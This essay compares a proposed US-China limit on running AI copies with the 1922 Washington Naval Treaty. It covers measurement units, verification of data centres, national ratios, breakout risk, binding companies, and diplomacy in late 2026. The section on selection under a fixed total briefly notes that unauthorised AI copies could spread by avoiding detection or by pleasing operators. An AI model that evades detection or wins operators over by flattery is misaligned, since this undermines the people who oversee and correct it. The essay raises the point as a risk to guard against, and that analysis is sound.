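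Language models read and write text as tokens, which are fragments of words. A cap on output tokens would limit how much the copies produce, and AI companies already count tokens to charge their customers. But developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so a model that used longer fragments could write the same report with fewer of them. A developer could also use more computation to produce each token. The cap would also count a token of small talk the same as a token of a working cyberattack. The weight of shell fired per minute was a similarly incomplete measure of a cruiser's guns.

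| Unit | What it measures | Ways to game it | Nearest naval feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | How many AI systems are working at once | Put agents under one controller, or give each copy more tasks | The lists of named ships |
| H100-equivalents | How much computing the hardware can do | Use chips with more memory, or scatter them over small sites | Standard displacement |
| Operations | How much computing the chips actually do | Improve the algorithms, or under-report use | For one model, the 35,000-ton limit; for a state's total, a cap on miles steamed, which no treaty set |
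| Tokens | How much text the copies produce | Use longer tokens, or more computing per token | Weight of shell fired per minute |

### One million chips before and after better software

All the numbers in this example are invented. A state owns one million chips, each equivalent to one H100, and a copy needs eight of them, so the state can run 125,000 copies. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second, so together they write 540 billion tokens a day. Engineers then improve the software so that a copy does the same work with half the computing. The table shows what the state could do if an agreement had capped one of the four quantities at its starting level.

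| Quantity capped | Copies after the improvement | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at 1,000,000 | 250,000 | Twice as many copies on the same hardware |
| Operations, at the old daily total | 250,000 | Twice as many copies for the same computing work |
| Copies, at 125,000 | 125,000 | Twice the computing power that each copy now needs |
| Tokens, at 540 billion a day | 125,000 at the old speed, or 250,000 at half speed | Twice the computing power available for each token |

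Caps on chips or operations would let the number of copies grow. A cap on copies would prevent that, but the state could still make each copy more capable or use the 500,000 spare chips to train a better model. Capping both copies and chips would not solve this, because the same million chips would still do twice as much useful work as before.

The parties could try to lower the chip ceiling as software improved. They would then need to agree on how to measure software progress, and each state would have a reason to hide its best methods. The 1929 yardstick for comparing cruisers met with similar secrecy, even though ships are much easier to compare than software.

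A rival watching from outside also couldn't tell whether the state was running 125,000 copies or 250,000, because the same chips in the same buildings would draw about the same power either way.

### Finding the data centres

The Washington treaty benefited because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide", as 19FortyFive puts it. AI copies are hard to define and easy to hide, but most of them run in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily states could find data centres of different sizes. The last column adds the number of copies at each site, assuming eight chips per copy, which is an invented figure.

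| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | How easy it is to find | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy, from its size and power use | 12,500 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 125 |
| Below 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 12 at most |

A state that wanted to exceed a limit of 125,000 copies by 10 percent would need another 100,000 chips. Rivals would probably find a single site that held them all, but they might miss 100 sites of 1,000 chips each. A few hundred extra copies would be much easier to hide, but they would hardly change the balance between two states that each ran 125,000.

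States could also count chips as they leave the factory. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. In 1922 each of the five powers had its own shipyards, so there was no comparable place to count warships. China's growing chip industry reduces the advantage of having so few producers.

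Smuggling and rented computing would make a limit even harder to check. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. If a Chinese company ran copies on chips in another country, the parties would need a rule for which country's total included those copies. The location of the chips would be easier to check, but who was using them might matter more to the balance of power.

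### Which naval methods would still work

Declarations would carry over well to chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that, if governments gave them physical access, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could also require data centres to log how they use their computers. These logs could record how many copies were running at any moment, but inspectors could not check that number by eye, as they could check a chip register by counting the chips.

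A power meter gives a rough idea of the total computing in a building, much as a ship's draught gave a rough idea of her weight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting meters and other sensors inside data centres, with satellite images only as a supplement. Inspectors would compare the measured total with the sum of the uses the operator had declared, and a gap would suggest undeclared computing.

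Intelligence gathering might work better for AI copies than it did for warships. An engineer who can see the software that assigns jobs to chips could find out how many copies are running, whereas few naval attachés saw a shipbuilder's weight calculations. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but they depend on insiders being willing to talk and unable to lie undetected.

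States would need inspections inside data centres to find out what runs on the chips without relying on informants. The naval treaties had no on-site inspections. Scher and colleagues propose letting inspectors stay on site, take power and network readings, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Baker and colleagues also propose building security features into the chips and using devices to intercept the data passing between them.

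Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If an operator left a tenth of its work out of its log, and inspectors found out what 30 randomly chosen chips were doing, the chance that they would miss all the hidden work would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. Finding out reliably what a chip is doing is harder. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a rerun as an unsolved research problem. They expect that states could get around both the built-in features and the attached devices until researchers have made substantial progress.

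*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic, finding that within a few years states could check both the development and the use of AI in data centres if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built hardware.

A copy limit would also be harder to verify than a ban on training new models. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. One method they describe is to connect chips with slow cables, which would prevent training but still let the chips run existing models. That would help enforce a training ban but not a copy limit.

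States would also worry that an inspector who could see what every chip was doing might learn about a company's models or a government's military plans. The draft therefore allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but a military data centre is also where a rival would most suspect extra copies.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that a new organisation monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and automatically send inspectors when it detects unusual computing activity. Inspections would be automatic because states are often unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. Britain's silence about Italy's overweight cruiser *Gorizia* in 1936 supports the idea. But a state that doubled its copies through better software might show no unusual activity to trigger an inspection.

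Governments may refuse such inspections. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks. Governments that would not let inspectors see what their chips were running might still agree to limit the number of chips at large sites. They would have to accept that every improvement in software could raise the number of copies.

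## National shares, capability per copy and exit under an AI copy limit

If the United States and China agreed on what to count, they would still have to decide how much each could have. No governments have negotiated a copy limit, so predictions of how one would work have to rely on cases like the naval treaties and on estimates of who owns AI hardware.

### The ratio that existing strength would give

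Hughes derived his ratio from the ships each navy had, plus the work already done on unfinished ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is a country's stock of AI chips, because it determines how many copies the country can run. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. On the treaty's scale, with the United States at 5, China would have about 0.7, which means it could run about 139,000 copies for every million the United States could run.

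That estimate, published in October 2026, is probably the most reliable available because it is based on customs records and production data. Other counts differ widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. In ChinaTalk's October 2026 podcast *The Lithography Lever*, one speaker estimated that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China had about one million, plus almost another million that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

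*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) used announced plans to project data centres' electrical power by 2030 at 35.3 gigawatts for the United States and 2.5 for China. By contrast, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese state research institute that puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" at 39 percent and the United States' at 31 percent.

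| Measure | United States | China | China's number if the United States has 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent computing capacity" (Chinese institute) | 31% | 39% | 6.3 |
| AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Computing power supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Data-centre power planned for 2030 | 35.3 GW | 2.5 GW | 0.35 |
| H100-equivalents, with China's rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 30 million | 2 million | 0.33 |

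The estimates differ partly because of what each count leaves out. Announced plans probably miss many Chinese projects, and ChinaTalk's first million covers only Chinese-designed chips, so it omits the Nvidia chips China has imported or smuggled. Counting chips instead of computing power also raises China's share. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power.

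Smuggling makes the ratio even harder to set. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. The gap between the low and high estimates is therefore about two thirds of China's estimated total. Customs records don't resolve this uncertainty, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

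Crediting countries for unfinished work would favour the United States, as it did in 1921. The American share of data-centre power was 67 percent in 2024 and would rise to 73 percent in 2030 if companies carried out their announced plans.

### Would China accept it?

Katō Tomosaburō accepted a ratio of 60 percent because he expected Japan to do worse in an arms race, and a Chinese negotiator could reason the same way. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. If these forecasts are right, China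 would get a better ratio now than later.

Nick Brown, a ChinaTalk podcast guest who has studied lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, offers a contrasting forecast. China imported about 90 machines of one advanced type a year in 2024–25, and if it continues at that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. A government that expected this would be foolish to accept a permanent limit of one seventh as many AI copies as the United States.

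China also seems to use its chips efficiently. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. This efficiency could make a small allowance easier for China to tolerate, but it could also persuade Beijing that each extra chip is worth having.

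China would probably refuse 5:0.7 as a permanent ratio. Japan's navy never forgave its government for accepting 5:3, and a Chinese minister would have to defend a figure less than a quarter as large as Japan's to people who had read that their country was already ahead. AI also has no equivalent of the Japanese navy's 1.5 rule. Without such a rule, Chinese generals could not insist on one exact share, but it would also be impossible for negotiators to show that a lower share was safe.

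### Equal ceilings, compensation and a changing ratio

Equal ceilings would remove the insult of unequal shares, but the two countries would still start with very different amounts of hardware. By ChinaTalk's figures, a common ceiling at China's level would make the United States retire 93 percent of its chips, while one at the American level would restrain only the United States until China's stock had grown fifteenfold. The United States rejected Japan's 1934 proposal for a common upper limit, which had the same defect, and would presumably reject equal ceilings on AI too.

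The two countries could instead have unequal hardware but an equal say in decisions. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first two members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. A veto would give the country with less hardware more than Britain offered Japan in 1934, which was a preamble that recognised equality only in words.

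A ratio with compensation would follow the bargain of 1922, when Japan accepted the lower number in return for a freeze on American bases, which reduced the danger that the lower ratio created. China's main complaint today is about access to chips, so the United States might relax its export controls up to the agreed ceiling. Both sides would be taking a larger risk than in 1922, when an unfortified island would stay unfortified for years and both navies could see it. The United States could not recall chips it had delivered, and China would be relying on licences that a later president might cancel.

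The London treaty of 1930 is a precedent for a ratio that changes on a schedule. It delayed the last American heavy cruisers so that Japan's share would fall only after the next conference. Suppose China's ceiling began at 14 percent of the American one and rose by five points a year, to 39 percent after five years. Both governments might accept this because they disagreed about the future. China could expect to fill its growing allowance, while the United States could expect Huawei to fall short, in which case the concession would have no effect. France gave up battleships in 1921 on similar reasoning. A scheduled ratio may be the most promising of the arrangements, but it is likely to break down when one of the forecasts fails. Japan gave notice of withdrawal before its share could fall, and the United States would have a growing reason to leave before China's share rose.

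Any ceiling stated in chips would also soon be out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The Washington treaty took effect eighteen months after the powers signed it, and at that rate the stock of chips would grow sixfold over the same period. Epoch AI's slower estimate, that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, still implies a fourfold increase. The parties would probably have to freeze their stocks from the day they announced a deal, much as the building holiday ran from the day of Hughes's speech.

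### Where the effort would go

If the number of copies were capped, a state that wanted more from its AI would improve each copy or run systems that did not count as copies. Navies did the equivalent of both under the Washington Naval Treaty.

| Shift | Naval case | Possible limit on a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | The G3 and N3 designs, with larger hulls or guns | A cap on the computation used in training |
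| Faster copies | 6-inch guns that fired three times as often as 8-inch guns | A cap on output speed, like the 20 knots allowed to some exempt ships in 1930 |
| More computing per copy | Old battleships with new decks and higher-firing guns | A cap on computation per copy |
| Systems defined as something else | The carrier *Ryūjō* and the *Chidori* torpedo boats | None; the parties would have to widen the definition |

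A limit on the model behind each copy would probably help most, because without it a state could replace all its copies with better models. It would also weaken fastest. The treaty's 35,000-ton limit remained meaningful for fifteen years, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap three years from now would match one that needs 27 times as much computation today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

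Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods and limit large training runs to techniques on an approved list. The naval treaties never restricted research or design, so Japan could design *Yamato* while the limits were in force.

Speed is easier to limit, at least in theory. A copy that works ten times as fast can do about ten copies' work on a task that one worker does in sequence. Operators would presumably run every copy at the maximum speed allowed, as navies built cruisers up to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, but limiting both speed and the number of copies would cap a state's total output.

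Extra computing per copy is harder to limit because the hardware changes so quickly. Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold by mid-2025. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the chips' total capacity to serve AI agents simultaneously grew 4.6-fold, while their total peak speed grew only 2.6-fold. A state with a fixed number of copies could have used all of that growth to make each copy think longer or handle more material. Even a state that kept its total peak speed constant by replacing old chips with new ones could have run about 77 percent more copies if its mix of chips had changed like the world's.

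The same estimate rates the GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, at eight times the H200 for this kind of work. A rule of eight chips per copy, written for the H200, would soon have allowed each copy the equivalent of 64 H200s. The estimate may be too high, since the GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput in a test on one model. But the rule would be out of date either way, so the parties would do better to limit computation than the number of chips.

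A limit on single units would not stop a state from running systems that fell outside the agreement's definition of AI. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement covering only machine learning could push researchers towards new kinds of AI that did not technically qualify. Their own definition is so broad that they think it may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. The naval record supports starting with a broad definition, since the treaty's exemption for small carriers led Japan to build *Ryūjō*. But a broad definition would be hard to enforce if a new kind of AI needed few specialised chips.

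### Selection under a fixed total

A cap on numbers may also leave competition among AI systems almost untouched. Suppose operators replace some of their copies every month, and system A is better than system B at winning places:

Ratio of A to B after t months = starting ratio × (a / b)^t

Here a and b are the factors by which systems A and B would multiply in a month if they had unlimited room. The formula does not include the total number of copies, so if the two start with equal numbers and A has a 20 percent advantage, A holds about 90 percent of the places after a year and almost 99 percent after two, whether the state is allowed a thousand copies or a million.

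A cap gives operators more reason to keep only the copies that accomplish the most, because each new copy takes the place of an existing one. Without a cap, an operator can try a new system and keep the old one too. The treaty had the same effect on battleships, because a navy had to scrap an old ship when its replacement entered service.

Limiting the capability of each model would stop models from gaining a place by being more capable, but they could still gain one in other ways, such as being agreeable to operators or, for unauthorised copies, avoiding detection.

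This is simple arithmetic, and nobody has tested it under a real cap. A cap would still help somewhat, because fewer copies would mean fewer chances for a dangerous variant to appear and less damage if one did. But if the main concern is which systems win, a rule on which models operators may copy would help more than a cap.

### Notice and breakout

Under the Washington treaty, a power that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice and then needed about three years to build new ships, so the other powers had about five years to respond. An operator with spare chips can start an AI copy in minutes, so almost all of the protection under a copy limit would have to come from the notice period, and whether that period gave any protection would depend on the hardware.

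Suppose two states may each run 125,000 copies, each copy needs eight chips, and each state owns exactly the million chips it needs. One state then gives two years' notice that it will withdraw. The growth rate is Emberson's, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Rule on hardware during the notice | Chips after two years | Copies on the first day of freedom | Multiple of the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|
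| No cap, with 3.3-fold growth a year | 10.9 million | 1.36 million | 10.9 |
| Cap of 2 million chips | 2 million | 250,000 | 2 |
| Cap of 1 million chips | 1 million | 125,000 | 1 |

With no cap on chips, the departing state could use the two-year notice period to lawfully build up enough chips to exceed the copy limit elevenfold in a day. Japan made similar preparations on a small scale when it designed submarine tenders for conversion into carriers. The other state could add chips too, but the notice would then only start a race, which the country with more chip factories would win. If chips were capped at the number needed to run the permitted copies, the departing state would have to buy more after it left, and its rivals could see them being shipped from the factory.

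Most countries with AI hardware also have chips used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026 and found that the leading AI developers used less than half of them. A copy limit that ignored the other chips would leave a reserve that could run more copies, and it would be much larger than Britain's reserve of forty fast merchant ships, which needed only guns to become cruisers.

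Even a strict cap on chips would leave breakout too fast for some states. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that kept its chips might defy their proposed agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding the infrastructure after decommissioning it might take a decade or more. They let states keep the chips to make the agreement politically acceptable, and rely on inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules. If a state gave notice that it was leaving, others could also refuse to sell it chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so this threat would weigh more heavily on China.

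An escalator clause would let the parties raise their ceilings if a country outside the agreement ran too many copies. If the American ceiling were one million and the Chinese one 139,000, an American increase of 10 percent would entitle China to the same percentage. The ratio would stay the same, but the United States would gain 100,000 copies and China about 14,000. A proportionate increase looks much less fair to the weaker party at 5:0.7 than it did at 5:3.

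The clause would also work much faster for AI copies than it did for warships. After the battleship limit rose in 1938, the first American ship to use it took almost five years to enter service, which left plenty of time to discover a mistake. Every party could add copies the same day in response to a false alarm. But operators can shut copies down, so the agreement could make each increase expire after a few months unless the parties renewed it.

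An escalator clause conflicts somewhat with a tight cap on hardware, because extra copies need chips to run on. The parties could each keep a sealed reserve of chips under inspection and open it when the clause applied. But a state that wanted to break out of the limit could also open its reserve, and larger reserves would leave the others with less warning.

### Binding the companies

Companies own most AI hardware, whereas navies owned and operated the warships of 1922, though private firms built many of them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Another Epoch AI estimate gives Google alone about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, which is about two and a half times the share it places in China.

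The treaty covered private yards by banning oversized ships "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" the parties. Scher and colleagues' draft similarly requires each state to prevent forbidden development anywhere within its borders and jurisdiction. The treaty's wording would work well for a limit on the power of a single model but badly for a limit on the total number of copies. If a Chinese company runs a copy in Malaysia, the copy is "for" a Chinese firm and "within" Malaysian jurisdiction, so both countries would have to count it. Export warships did not raise this problem because the treaty limited only their size, and two governments can apply the same size limit to one ship without difficulty.

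A recent American rule shows how a government might control computing that its rival's companies use abroad. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. It classifies companies by their ultimate owner, and treats a data centre as a possible violator if the operator will not identify its customers. The rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there. The naval treaty's ban on oversized ships applied both to ships built in a party's own yards, whoever the customer was, and to ships that foreign yards built for a party. A copy limit would likewise need to cover data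 centres in a party's own territory, whoever uses them, and foreign data centres that serve its companies.

Officials also have little idea how much computing such a rule affects. In *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, ChinaTalk estimated that two fifths of China's supply was rented, then lowered its estimate to one fifth after building a new model. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half. Enforcement is another weakness. According to data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the controls.

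A government would then have to divide its national allowance among companies, which the naval treaty's signatories did not have to do. Dividing it by existing holdings would favour Google, and an auction would favour the richest companies. Either way, the simplest way to enforce the limit would probably be to license data centres, make each operator report the copies it runs, and revoke the licence of any operator that lied.

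Two of the treaty's other clauses suggest problems that negotiators might overlook. Article XVII stopped a power at war from seizing warships its yards were building for other countries. The United States hosts most of the world's AI chips, and in a crisis it could take over those rented by foreign customers and run its own copies on them within hours. Article XVIII barred transfers of warships to foreign navies. A similar ban would not work for AI models that have already been published, and 80,000 Hours reports that most Chinese developers publish their best ones. Anyone with enough chips can run a published model, so only control of the chips would limit the number of copies.

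### Where matters stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. They announced the talks in September, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November", and the State Council said "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported the White House's date.

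On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

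The most specific result concerned military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's confirms it.

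None of this puts a ceiling on chips, models or copies, and Trump seems opposed to one. On the day he met Xi, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for international cooperation and shared access, but neither amounts to accepting a limit. Analysts quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year, and one said Xi's aim was to keep talking.

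Supporters of binding limits argue that waiting makes them harder to agree on and verify. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which even those that fear the result keep racing because others will. Delay spreads more chips to more places and makes governments more likely to build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not exist on a large scale yet. They add, in a point that bears directly on copies, that once developers have trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive inspection.

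Opponents in the United States answer that China would not slow down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts". 80,000 Hours replies that China keeps up partly by using American chips, so the United States could slow down without losing its lead if it cut off the supply.

That reply supports export controls more than a treaty. Hughes could not stop Japan from building battleships, so he had to offer to scrap American ones in return for limits on Japan's. The United States can now restrict China's access to hardware without limiting its own, so it has less reason to bargain. But if Brown is right that China could match American chipmaking within a decade, the United States has more to offer now than it will have later, and China has a reason to wait.
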